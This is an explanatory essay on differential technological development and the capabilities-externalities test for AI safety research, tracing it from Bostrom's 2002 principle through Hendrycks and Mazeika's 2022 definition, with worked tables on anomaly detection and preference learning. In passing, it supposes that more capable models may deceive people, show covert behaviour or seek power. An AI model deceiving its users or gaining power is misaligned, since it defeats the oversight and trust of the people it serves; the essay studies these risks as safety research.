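# How the capabilities-externalities test was extended from AI safety methods to benchmarks

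## Differential technological development and its early use in AI, 2002 to 2020

Some AI safety researchers use the capabilities-externalities test to judge whether their own work improves AI systems' safety more than their general capabilities. A group of machine-learning researchers wrote the test down in 2021 and 2022 for methods of training AI systems and detecting their faults. It then spread to benchmarks, the tests and rankings used to compare AI systems. When a safety researcher publishes a benchmark that every developer then tries to pass, the question is whether those efforts improve safety more than general capabilities.

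Whether a safety test encourages safety work depends on how developers can raise their scores. If a test rewards caution, and developers can raise the score only by making a system more cautious, then work on raising the score is safety work. But if bigger and more capable systems score higher whatever developers do about caution, the test mostly gives developers another reason to build such systems, and nobody learns much about safety from rising scores.

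A *dataset* is a collection of examples for training or testing a system. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems get comparable marks, just as a driving test uses the same manoeuvres and marking sheet for every candidate. A *leaderboard* is a public ranking by those marks, and entrants start to plan around it. *General capabilities* are abilities that help with most tasks. In a person, these would be things like reading quickly, reasoning well and planning ahead, which make nearly any office job easier. Touch-typing is too narrow to count, and honesty doesn't count because it is a disposition rather than an ability.

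*Externality* is an economics term for a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou developed the idea in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was a railway engine whose sparks set fire to the woods beside the line, so that the owner of the woods bears part of the cost of the railway. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when a lamp at a private door lights the street. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika borrowed the word for gains in general capabilities that come as a side effect of safety work.

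### Bostrom's principle of 2002

The worry behind the test is much older than its name. Accounts of it usually start with a short passage in *Existential Risks*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) on disasters that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

Bostrom started from the premise that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and a technology that needs no rare materials or large factories is hard for inspectors to detect. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, such as a ban on ozone-depleting chemicals. It would not be enough for nanobots that copy themselves in the wild, because a single breach could end humanity.

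He argued that people still have some power over how fast various technologies develop, and potentially over the order in which they arrive. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which he defined as trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. He wanted defences against nanotechnological attack to be ready before many independent powers had the means to attack. He also wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors to be developed sooner, and biological weapons as late as possible. Even his most drastic recommendation followed this principle. He allowed that a coalition of states might, as a last resort, use force against a country that refused to regulate advanced nanotechnology, but he meant the regulation to last only until reliable countermeasures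 existed.

The passage also covers work that helps attackers and defenders equally. Bostrom called such work neutral for security, unless countries "we identify as responsible" do it and so widen their lead. Much AI safety research turned out to have similarly mixed effects, so the passage is still relevant outside nanotechnology.

When Nick Bostrom first stated the principle in 2002, he counted faster progress towards superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, as protective. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that having it early could shorten the period between the first dangerous nanoreplicators and an adequate defence against them, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) objected that superintelligence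 makes matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. He suspected that few people would now class work on superintelligence as protective, and wondered how much that label depends on which danger people happen to be discussing. In 2002, many people worried publicly about nanotechnology, but few about AI.

Nielsen thought the premise about bans was too dismissive. A door lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar, and public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without an outright ban, by making them expensive to pursue. The historical record is mixed. In his chapter *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, who also co-wrote a paper on the subject, reviewed a long series of attempts to restrict technologies. American export controls on encryption largely failed in the 1990s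 because code is easy to copy. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has largely held, and so have the bans on human reproductive cloning, though hardly anybody wanted cloning. None of these restrictions was completely effective, but Sandberg found that bans tend to work where the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, where few people want the technology, and where one body decides and enforces.

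AI is an awkward fit for that list. The most advanced systems need enormous teams and resources, which ought to make them controllable, but as Nielsen pointed out, tiny teams with limited resources can often outperform them a few years later. So Bostrom's premise looks overstated for the most advanced AI at any given time, but closer to right for AI that was the most advanced some years earlier.

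### Speed, order and ratio

Bostrom mentioned rate and sequence close together, and people who appeal to his principle often switch between three criteria without noticing. The first is absolute speed, or how soon the dangerous technology arrives. The second is order of arrival, or whether the protective technology arrives first. The third is the ratio of protective progress to dangerous progress.

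Suppose a dangerous technology needs 50 units of work, the protection against it needs 100, and the world currently does 5 units of work on each per year.

| Case | Protective work per year | Dangerous work per year | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Years unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 5 | 5 | year 10 | year 20 | 10 |
| Everything at half speed | 2.5 | 2.5 | year 20 | year 40 | 20 |
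| A safety project with a side effect | 8 | 6 | year 8.3 | year 12.5 | 4.2 |
| A purely protective project | 12 | 5 | year 10 | year 8.3 | 0 |

If *p* and *d* are the yearly rates of protective and dangerous work, and *P* and *D* are the total amounts of work each technology needs, protection arrives first only when *p*/*d* is greater than *P*/*D*, which is 2 in this example. The safety project with a side effect raises *p*/*d* from 1 to 1.33 and cuts the unprotected period by more than half, so anyone who judges by the ratio will approve of it. But it also brings the danger forward by twenty months, and the danger still arrives before the protection. Halving the pace of all work delays the danger by ten years, but leaves the ratio unchanged and doubles the unprotected period.

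Those who argue for limits on absolute speed would say that the half-speed case in the table is unfair because it slows mitigation along with the technology, and they have a point. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that the main reason to go slowly is to learn how risky a technology is before it has grown large. It adds that slow expansion also buys time for mitigation, such as new laws, vaccines or AI safety research. In its model, the technology passes from a bad state to a good one at a rate that never rises, and may fall, as its scale grows, so mitigation continues while the technology is held back.

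The effect of a slowdown therefore depends largely on whether protective work can proceed without the dangerous kind. Nielsen noted that AI companies often argue it can't, and that progress on making systems safe requires building better systems. If they are right, a general slowdown looks more like the half-speed row than its supporters would wish. If safety research can make substantial progress with existing systems, slowing only the new ones improves speed, order and ratio.

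Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for caring less about the overall speed of progress. *Differential technological development*, a summary of the subject on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his thought experiment in which replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 makes the nineteenth century much more pleasant, but in the long run only makes the same things happen a hundred years sooner. Because progress must eventually level off, he argued, its overall speed affects the distant future much less than the mix of what gets developed. This argument concerns the very long term, so someone who cares mainly about the next fifty years needn't accept it.

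Delay also carries its own risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates state risk, which builds up for every year that humanity stays in a vulnerable condition, from step risk, which comes with a single transition such as the arrival of superintelligence. AI probably carries the largest step risk, so an extra year of delay may well lower the total risk, even if nobody can delay the other dangerous technologies. A delay of centuries probably would not, because returns to alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) presumably diminish, and at some point another year of it removes less risk than the possible arrival of, say, self-replicating nanotechnology adds. This is a weaker form of Bostrom's old argument for early superintelligence, since it only opposes delaying indefinitely.

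### The principle in writing on AI, 2012 to 2020

Bostrom had written about technologies, but much of what makes AI safe or unsafe is theory. *Intelligence Explosion*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), therefore widened the principle to *differential intellectual progress*, which means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. Both then worked at the Singularity Institute, a small research group concerned with machine superintelligence. For AI, they recommended that work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety outpace work on capability, so that people develop safe superhuman AI before superhuman AI of an arbitrary kind.

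That recommendation combines a condition on relative rates of progress ("outpace") with one on order of arrival ("before"). As the table shows, safety can outpace capability for years and still arrive late if it started far enough behind. The recommendation was still a real change, because Muehlhauser and Salamon separated dangerous from protective work within a single field, whereas Bostrom had mostly separated one field from another, such as work on pathogens from work on vaccines. Brian Tomasik, an essayist, instead applied the wider term more broadly, tentatively suggesting that the social sciences and a cosmopolitan outlook should advance faster relative to technology as a whole.

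Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an online reconstruction of the book's reasoning, the principle calls for retarding dangerous technologies, "especially ones that raise the level of existential risk". The reconstruction applies the principle to whether to slow the development of machine superintelligence itself, a major change from listing superintelligence among the technologies to accelerate.

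The book also answers the objection that trying to steer technology is futile. The extracts in *Differential technological development* show that Bostrom stated this objection in a strong form, which he called the *technological completion conjecture*. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give it. He then argued that even if something like this is true, there is still reason to steer. A technology's effect on the world depends on when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and funders can influence each of these by providing or withholding money.

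None of this gave working researchers practical guidance. The first person to ask for it explicitly seems to have been David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, in *Project Proposal*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the forum, dates the post to 6 August 2019. Krueger described a rough consensus that people in AI safety shouldn't worry much about the effect of their projects on capabilities, and that new researchers might even advance capabilities to build a career. He thought the best argument for this was that if you don't do something, somebody else will, probably within six months. He mostly agreed with it. He had avoided ambitious projects in the past out of concern about capabilities, and each time he soon saw someone else do what he had been considering.

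It bothered him that nobody, as far as he knew, had examined the question thoroughly. The consensus was also very convenient for those who held it, and he suggested that motivated reasoning and groupthink might explain it. He proposed that one to four people spend some time on the question, up to perhaps two years if it proved tractable, and write practical guidelines on when a safety researcher should worry about advancing capabilities, how to judge the size of the effect, and whether it should stop a project or only change how the researcher publishes it. He saw a possible link to the debate over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first declined to release in full.

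By then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, was keeping some of its research secret, and Krueger thought it had good reasons. He still thought it might be worth publishing some unusual ideas that could advance capabilities, because a hit paper would earn the institute credibility among machine-learning researchers, whose attitude he considered critical for getting good policy. A safety researcher can thus have a safety reason for wanting a capabilities result, which makes any accounting of side effects harder.

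The post asks for a method but doesn't offer one, and it drew 11 comments. In June 2020, Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* addressed the broader question of how, and by what principles, to steer technical AI research with more attention to humanity's survival. At the end of 2020, the field had a principle and a well-argued reason to apply it within AI research, but no agreed way to tell whether a given project satisfied it.

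### Objections to steering, and the replies

The most damaging objection is that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be defensive. Nielsen gave examples on which informed people disagree. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but it may tempt its owner to strike first. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with superintelligent machines, or they might give companies and governments a hold over people's minds. Nielsen had heard some people call them "obviously" defensive and others "obviously" offensive. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. Sandberg added the case of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar in the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Military censors saw no reason to stop him from publishing the work, and American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project.

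Sandberg replied that people can still foresee some of a technology's effects, even if unreliably. For example, solar power is fairly obviously good on balance, and a new long-lived environmental toxin is fairly obviously bad. Prediction is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, such as the energy of nuclear reactions. It is also easier when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch what happens. But he conceded that the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies because they have many indirect effects. This is a large concession for AI, since general capabilities are general-purpose more or less by definition. Nielsen concluded that judgments about what counts as protective need regular revision and independent assessors from diverse backgrounds.

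A related objection, that protective and dangerous uses draw on the same knowledge, goes back at least to John von Neumann. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, in which he wrote that technologies and their underlying sciences are so intertwined that only ending all technological progress could hold back the harmful part. He thought any separation into useful and harmful subjects "would probably diffuse into nothing in a decade". In AI, the useful and the harmful can be even harder to separate. An AI safety textbook, in its section *Safety and General Capabilities*, gives the example of a language model that gets better at avoiding harmful answers as it becomes more capable. The same improvement in reasoning may also make it better at deceiving people.

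But a decade's lead can be enough, because differential development only needs protection to be ahead while the danger is new. This is possible even when the protective and dangerous technologies draw on the same science. Sandberg's clearest case is encryption. Everyone in the field knows that a full-scale quantum computer would break nearly all current encryption systems, and the American National Security Agency, Google and others are working to deploy resistant ones before such a computer exists.

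In *Differential technology development*, published just after this period, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) gave the fullest defence of steering technological development. Their main precedent is clean energy, where governments and companies deliberately advanced low-emission technologies to reduce a harm that other technologies were causing. They argued that three kinds of technology can reduce such harms. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a power plant. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the technology that causes it. Substitutes do the same job as the risky technology with less risk. Using any of these requires foreseeing technologies' effects and being able to change their relative timing, both of which they found "sometimes viable".

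*Differential technology development* (2022) became more cautious in revision. The original abstract, kept in Oxford's repository, presents a "principle" and adds that it may still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. The December 2023 revision instead presents a "consideration", one of several lenses for generating options that then need a fuller assessment. The forum post that announced the preprint, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, also notes merit in a broad definition of technology that includes methods, techniques and the design of institutions. Under that definition, a benchmark is also a technology, and the same questions can be asked about it as about a vaccine.

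Still, these precedents are easier cases than AI. Solar panels don't make coal plants work better, but a method that makes a language model more reliable may well make it more useful for everything else. Defences may also have to be very good. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers a world where powerful AI spreads to many actors, including terrorists, is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology there, because it would have to work in every relevant domain and some future weapons may be much easier to build than to block. The paper does accept that speeding up defences might avoid some of the risks. The objection therefore seems to count much more against relying on differential development alone than against doing it at all.

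Krueger partly accepted the objection that one actor changes little. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that people use this objection selectively. Scientists say that cutting their funding is futile because others will do the work anyway, but, according to the extracts in *Differential technological development*, one rarely hears them say "Please do not increase our funding" on the same grounds. He suspected self-serving bias, but also saw how the reasoning could be sincere. Suppose a technology gives its inventors a small benefit *B* and imposes a larger harm *H* on everybody. Each possible inventor can think that *H* will happen regardless, so they may as well collect *B*. Even fairly altruistic people can reason this way, and if all of them do, the harm happens. This is the same kind of externality as in Pigou's railway example, except that the harm falls on the whole world instead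 of the woods. Nielsen made a similar point about markets. He thought they supply safety well when customers can see that they bear the risk, as in aviation, but badly when the harm is slow, diffuse or falls on third parties.

The problem gets worse as more groups become able to release a harmful technology on their own, an effect Sandberg and others call the *unilateralist's curse*. If each of *n* groups wrongly decides to release it with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With a 5% chance of error and twenty groups, that is 64%. The same arithmetic favours protection. If each of twenty funders has an 80% chance of wrongly passing over a good protective project, the chance that at least one funds it is still about 99%. Sandberg therefore put more hope in speeding up protective technology than in holding back dangerous technology,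 which requires near-unanimity. New money for a field also meets less resistance than cuts do. He expected the approach to fail where the parties see their situation as zero-sum.

Publishing a benchmark is a unilateral act of this kind. A single research group can do it, and if other developers adopt the benchmark, it can redirect the work of a whole field. The excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway is therefore weaker for benchmarks than for most research, at least where no rival group was about to publish something similar. A benchmark that mostly rewards general capabilities can likewise be published if only one group thinks it is a good idea.

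## The test as written for safety methods, 2021 and 2022

The capabilities-externalities test first appeared in 2022. It grew out of a research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, September 2021), which doesn't contain the test. The agenda was meant to give machine-learning researchers a list of safety problems they could start on at once. It sorted the problems into robustness (withstanding attacks and freak events), monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment (giving systems good objectives and getting them to act on them) and external safety (protecting the surroundings in which people use AI, for example against cyberattacks). It uses the word *externalities*, but in a remark about corporations that don't pay for the harm they cause. The revised version doesn't contain the test either, though one appendix table calls the fourth area "Systemic Safety",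 its usual name from 2022 on.

Two passages come close to the later test. In one, Hendrycks and colleagues said they focused on cases where "greater capabilities can be expected to decrease safety", or where the problems would otherwise get harder within the decade. This criterion is about how progress in capabilities affects a safety problem, whereas the later test is about how progress on the problem affects capabilities. These effects can differ. For example, a system that carries out longer tasks may do more accidental damage, so greater capability makes the problem worse. But better foresight, which would prevent some of that damage, would also make the system better at nearly everything else.

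The other passage is about cybersecurity. The group feared that attackers might gain an advantage over defenders and recommended working on techniques that are "clearly defensive". This applies Bostrom's principle to a single field and, like his original, leaves readers to judge what counts as defensive.

Some of the group's other suggestions would have needed closer scrutiny under the later test. The group wanted systems that can philosophise at an expert level, perhaps starting with one that scores well in the philosophy olympiad. It also wanted systems that forecast world events from scattered sources and point out considerations that political leaders have missed. All of these need a good deal of general reasoning. The group rated each problem for importance, neglectedness and tractability, but not for how solving it might affect capabilities.

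One reason may be the 2021 paper's audience. Hendrycks later explained that it was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. Without that discussion, it is hard to explain to a machine-learning researcher why making a model more accurate could be a downside.

### The definition of 2022

Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside had that discussion in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 sequence of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. They thought that more theoretical AI safety research could not absorb many more people. The machine-learning community could, and it had a good record of solving technical problems by breaking them into small parts and measuring progress on each. But recruiting a whole research community is risky if its safety work also speeds up AI. A dozen people who occasionally improve capabilities as a by-product probably won't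 change the pace of the field, but thousands might. So one of the three pillars of their approach was to keep capabilities externalities small. The other two were the working habits of machine learning and attention to the organisations and incentives around AI systems.

A companion paper, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), gives the formal definition. It starts with a researcher who turns a safety goal into a metric and tries to build a model that scores better on it. The researcher may improve the metric alone or along with the model's general capabilities. Only the second case involves a capabilities externality. Calling this externality a side effect is slightly misleading, since the gain in capabilities may be the reason the safety score rose.

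Hendrycks and Mazeika called the effect of capabilities on safety mixed, since a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but also do more damage. They noted that intellectual virtues are distinct from moral ones in people, so someone can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind. One reader of the posts accepted this for humans but wondered why it should hold for every possible agent. If enough intelligence reliably produced good behaviour, the test would lose most of its purpose, because capabilities research would be safety research. But the argument only requires that nobody can count on this, which is a much easier claim to defend.

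For the test to work, researchers have to agree on what a general capability is. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave as examples accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and making sequences of decisions in typical environments. They wrote "typical" because of the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that, roughly, no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every task anybody could define, including absurd ones. "General" therefore has to mean across the tasks that people care about.

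The posts have a much longer list, which includes prediction, classification, efficiency, planning, research ability, data compression, internet access and recursive self-improvement (a system's ability to make itself more capable). It leaves out specialised applications such as climate modelling. Efficiency and scalability are not obviously abilities, since they describe how cheaply a system learns or runs, but they make sense on the list because a cheaper method lets a developer build a stronger system for the same money.

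The most disputable entries are helpfulness and executing clear instructions. Many people would say that a model that does what its user asks is aligned in that respect, and that making it do so is safety work. Classifying both as capabilities settles part of the later argument about preference learning before anyone has measured anything. One reason to do so anyway is that an assistant that follows instructions better is more useful for almost any purpose, including harmful ones.

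### The two measurements

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended that researchers first measure how much their method improves the safety metric it targets, such as how well a model detects unusual inputs or how often it answers correctly under attack. Researchers should then measure whether the method can raise general capabilities, using a metric that tends to rise with them. They suggested accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and reward in Atari video games. With both measurements, researchers can tell whether the method improves the safety-capabilities balance. The paper's appendix includes the X-Risk Sheet, a form for reporting this kind of analysis.

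The paper illustrates this with a diagram of three models, A, B and C. The table below gives them invented scores and adds a fourth model, D. Suppose that among ordinary models, each extra point of capability comes with 1.6 extra points of safety. A model with capability *K* would then have an expected safety score of 60 + 1.6 × (*K* − 70).

| Model | Capability | Safety | Safety expected from the trend | Difference |
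|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the starting point | 70 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 66 | 60 | +6 |
| C | 75 | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| D | 75 | 72 | 68 | +4 |

C gained eight points of safety over A, and B gained six. C scores higher on safety, but its added capability accounts for its whole gain, because C is five points more capable than A and five points of capability normally bring 5 × 1.6 = 8 points of safety. Any other method that raised A's capability as much would probably have raised its safety as much. B's six points are all beyond what its capability would predict.

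Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote of improving the "safety-capabilities ratio", "so to speak", and the phrase is misleading if taken literally. Dividing safety by capability gives 0.86 for A, 0.94 for B and 0.91 for C, which makes C appear to have improved the balance. The trend is steeper than A's own ratio, so any model that moves up the trend from A will have a higher ratio. It is more meaningful to compare the models by their distance from the trend, shown in the last column.

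The recommendation contains two standards. The weaker one requires a method to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and D meets it by beating the trend by four points. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested a stricter standard for more cautious researchers, under which a method should be roughly orthogonal to general capabilities, leaving them about where they were. D fails this standard because it is five points more capable than A, while B meets both. The weaker standard depends only on the ratio of protective to dangerous progress, and the stricter one also depends on speed. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Bostrom's 2002 article where they urge safety researchers to improve safety "differentially".

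The stricter standard also has the advantage that a small research group with a few models to test can check it more reliably than the lenient one. To judge C or D, a researcher has to know the slope of the trend, and estimating it takes results from many comparable models. If the true slope were 1.2 instead of 1.6, C's expected safety score would be 66, and C would count as a differential improvement of two points. The verdict on B would be the same at any slope, because B's capability didn't change.

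A method can also fail by lowering capabilities. A model with safety 62 and capability 66 would be 8.4 points above the trend, the best result by that measure, but a developer would have to give up four points of capability to get it. The pair warned in the posts that lowering capabilities probably won't help in practice, since developers may then not use the method. Reducing the capability lost to a safety feature also counts as safety research, on the grounds that future developers will weigh the drawbacks when they decide which features to include.

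The second measurement is the weaker of the two. A method might leave ImageNet accuracy unchanged and still improve performance on language tasks, or give other researchers an idea that improves capabilities generally. The recommended question is whether a method *can be used* to raise capabilities, which is broader than whether it raised one score in one experiment. No single proxy can answer the broader question, so a flat result on ImageNet is some evidence of a small externality, but not proof. Other factors the posts mention include how much compute and data a method needs and how easily others can implement it.

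### Anomaly detection and ImageNet accuracy

The measured evidence for the approach comes from anomaly detection, which means detecting when an input is unlike the data a system was trained on. For example, a model trained to recognise dog breeds should flag a photograph of a lorry. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended this work in 2021 because such a detector can warn a human operator or trigger a fail-safe, as alarms do in a nuclear power plant.

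Researchers usually evaluate detectors by AUROC, the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*. The detector gives each input a number for how unusual it looks, and inputs above a threshold chosen by the operator trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms. The curve shows this trade-off at every threshold, and the area under it summarises the curve in one figure.

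That area is also the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher number than a randomly chosen normal input. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three anomalies get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three normal images get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of an anomaly and a normal image, the anomaly has the higher number in all but one, the pair 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 89%. Guessing would get 50%, and a perfect detector 100%.

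Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted this score against ImageNet accuracy for a range of models. Ordinary models that classified pictures more accurately were usually also better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher could report progress on anomaly detection just by using a more accurate classifier. One marked point on the plot is a method from capabilities research that improves anomaly detection in this way and falls on the trend line. Another is a safety method that lies above the line because it detects anomalies better than its accuracy would predict.

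The version of the plot in the posts also gives the AUROC that the line would reach if it continued to 100% accuracy, which is only about 88%. A classifier that never made a mistake on ImageNet would then still rank an anomaly below a normal picture in roughly one comparison out of eight. The pair concluded that better classification alone will never produce very good anomaly detection, so researchers need to shift the line up and not just move along it.

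The 88% figure comes from extending a straight line beyond existing models, and real trends can bend near the top of a scale. The points well above the line are firmer evidence, because they show directly that people can improve this safety metric without much change in accuracy. But they are good evidence only for anomaly detection, where researchers often take a finished model and look for better ways to measure its uncertainty, which leaves its accuracy unchanged. The posts give adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to fool a model, as another easy case, since almost none of the papers in that area had improved ordinary accuracy.

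A good score on the safety metric may also mean little in practice. Suppose one input in a thousand is anomalous, and a detector catches 90% of anomalies while raising false alarms on 5% of normal inputs. Out of a million inputs, it will catch 900 anomalies and raise nearly 50,000 false alarms, so about 98% of its alarms will be false. Operators soon ignore alarms when so many are false, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues had asked for detectors with few false alarms as well as high detection rates. The two-step procedure does not test the safety metric itself, so a method can pass by improving a number that hardly matters to anyone running the system.

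Advances in capabilities often improved safety too. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general dataset, makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. So does self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. Hendrycks and Mazeika had co-written papers on these safety benefits in 2019, so they were partly reclassifying their own earlier results. The benefits were real, but researchers had developed both techniques to make models more capable and would have done so without help from safety researchers.

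### Learning what users prefer

The most consequential verdict was on *preference learning*. In its usual form, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. The safety argument for it is that people often can't write down exactly what they mean, so an AI system should learn it. By 2022, companies were already using preference learning to make language models better at summarising, answering questions and writing code.

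According to Hendrycks and Mazeika, modelling preferences over a broad range of tasks "can amount to making models more generally intelligent", because users prefer smarter models. For example, a rater shown one computer program that works and one that crashes will choose the one that works, and training on that choice pushes the model towards writing better programs. With enough such choices across enough tasks, the model gets better at most of them. Makers of search engines, machine translation and advertising systems had been using people's choices in this way for years without thinking of it as safety research.

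A second complaint, unrelated to externalities, is that preferences over tasks can be inconsistent and depend heavily on circumstances, so they may be a poor guide in the unfamiliar world that very capable AI would bring. The recommended alternative was to model more enduring values, such as wellbeing, friendship and knowledge, together with moral considerations like keeping promises and not intending harm. These contain much less information about how to write a good summary or a working program, so a model gains less general skill by learning them.

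Whether preference learning passes the test depends on what the comparisons contain. Training on raters' choices between a refusal and clear instructions for hurting somebody mostly changes the model's disposition, while training on their choices between a good summary and a bad one mostly changes its skill. Real datasets contain both kinds of comparison, and the proportion of each would presumably determine how badly a given project failed.

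The posts and the paper supported this verdict with argument, though the pair had urged other researchers to measure rather than rely on intuition. It would have been useful to train two copies of a model, one on comparisons about tasks and the other on comparisons about conduct, and measure how far each moved on a capability score. The argument that users like capable models is convincing, but it gives only the direction of the effect. It doesn't show whether preference learning would also move a model off the trend, as D did, which would be enough to pass the weaker standard.

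Hendrycks also listed some arguments against the alternative, teaching a system explicit moral theories, but didn't endorse them. One is that ethics may be too unsettled to hand over to a machine, in which case learning people's preferences is more modest. Another is that models should perhaps learn to do what humans would do, which abstract moral theories don't describe well. Someone who accepts these arguments could agree that preference learning has a large externality and still think it the better safety method.

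### Should safety methods have to pass?

One objection is that some safety problems can't be studied without more capable systems. Hendrycks and colleagues gave this some support in their 2021 agenda, where they pointed out that larger models acquire abilities that smaller ones lack. Larger versions of GPT-3, for example, learned to do arithmetic, although nobody had trained them specifically for that. If deception or covert behaviour appears in the same way, a researcher with only weak models won't find it.

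Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that plenty of important and neglected safety problems don't need better systems. Advancing capabilities is "obviously not neglected", they wrote, and safety researchers can leave it to others and study the resulting systems. This is a good answer as long as there is enough safety work to do in the meantime and safety researchers can get access to the new systems. It is weaker for an outsider who wants to study a model that a company keeps private. They also conceded in the posts that if safety research ever became impossible without improving capabilities, there would be more reason to accept the side effect. They mainly objected to spending years on general capabilities in order to start on a safety problem later.

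In the second argument, a team that believes it has the best motives concludes that it should race to build powerful AI before less careful people do. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubted that anyone could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field, and thought that even a team with such a lead might do more good by putting the resources into safety research. Their second point is the stronger one. Every team can believe that its own motives are the best, and if they all act on that belief, the race speeds up.

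A third worry is that even safety research that passes the test may make AI systems look safe, leading companies to deploy them sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika conceded that researchers should guard against a false sense of security in the future, but pointed out that many companies in 2022 had no credible safety effort that could create one. A related point in the posts is that safer systems are more valuable commercially, so even a method like B could slightly hasten the arrival of dangerous AI. The pair thought this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They added that anyone who refuses to accept such small effects would have to stop talking about AI risk, since talking about it also draws attention and money to AI.

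Readers of the posts raised competition as an objection. One asked how the policy could work while Google competes with Facebook and China with the United States, since whoever adopted it would fall behind somebody who hadn't. The same reader suspected that a more reckless team would collect the rewards. This is a serious criticism of asking whole companies to stop advancing capabilities. But the test asks only safety researchers to choose different projects, and a company can let them do so while its other staff carry on as before. Adopting the policy therefore puts a company at little disadvantage, but it also does little to slow the company down.

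A deeper problem is that the case against C depends on what would have happened without it. According to the paper, C's safety gain counts for little because it would have come by default when other researchers raised capabilities. But then C's capability gain would also have come by default, so C did little harm. If nobody else would have produced it, C did more harm but also more good. Either way, the two effects increase or decrease together, as Krueger's colleagues had in effect argued when they told one another that somebody else would soon do the same work. The remaining argument against C is that the researcher who built it could have spent that scarce time building B, and very few people were working on models like B.

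This supports a preference for low-externality projects better than it supports a ban on all others. Turning down a project with a very large safety gain and a small capabilities externality could easily leave the world less safe. The weaker standard permits that trade, and according to the posts, it might be worth making. The stricter standard makes more sense as a default for a large community, where nobody can check every researcher's estimate of the benefits, and where people have an obvious interest in concluding that the project they already wanted to do is worth its side effects.

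### From single methods to whole research areas

The fifth post in the sequence applies the test to entire fields of research. For each, Hendrycks considered how much progress in general capabilities would help with the problem and how much progress on the problem would help with general capabilities. The second question is covered under the heading "Capabilities Externalities Analysis". The table gives the results for four areas of alignment research.

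| Area | Would more capable AI help with the problem? | Would work on the problem make AI more capable? | Advice for keeping the side effect small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness (getting systems not to gain more power than they need) | Probably not, since seeking power becomes a more workable strategy | No, it would restrict a system's options | None needed by default |
| Honesty (getting systems to assert only what they hold to be true) | Little evidence that it would | Little, though lie detectors could uncover knowledge that a model normally doesn't show | Study the model's concept of truth and avoid drawing out its knowledge |
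| Moral decision-making | Yes, since it depends on understanding the world | Little, unless researchers model task preferences | Use the understanding that models already have |
| Automated moral philosophy | Yes | A great deal, if researchers direct it badly | Apply existing systems to moral philosophy only |

A system that avoids gaining power will probably be somewhat less capable, so research on power-averseness passes the test easily, but it might not get used. Hendrycks noted that companies under competitive pressure would be tempted to drop the restriction, and critics asked what military would want such a system without an international agreement.

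Honesty passed partly because Hendrycks defined the area narrowly, choosing the word over the broader "truthfulness", which also covers accuracy. Automated moral philosophy kept its 2021 aim, but with a condition. Researchers should try to make systems superhuman at moral philosophy but not at research in general, and should use the abilities that systems already have. It isn't clear how well anyone could do this. Good philosophy requires careful argument, and a method that improved a system's arguments about ethics might well improve its arguments about chip design. Hendrycks observed that people with high IQs are not, by default, especially good at reasoning about fuzzy, abstract matters, but this is suggestive but rather weak evidence that a machine could improve at moral philosophy without improving at research in general.

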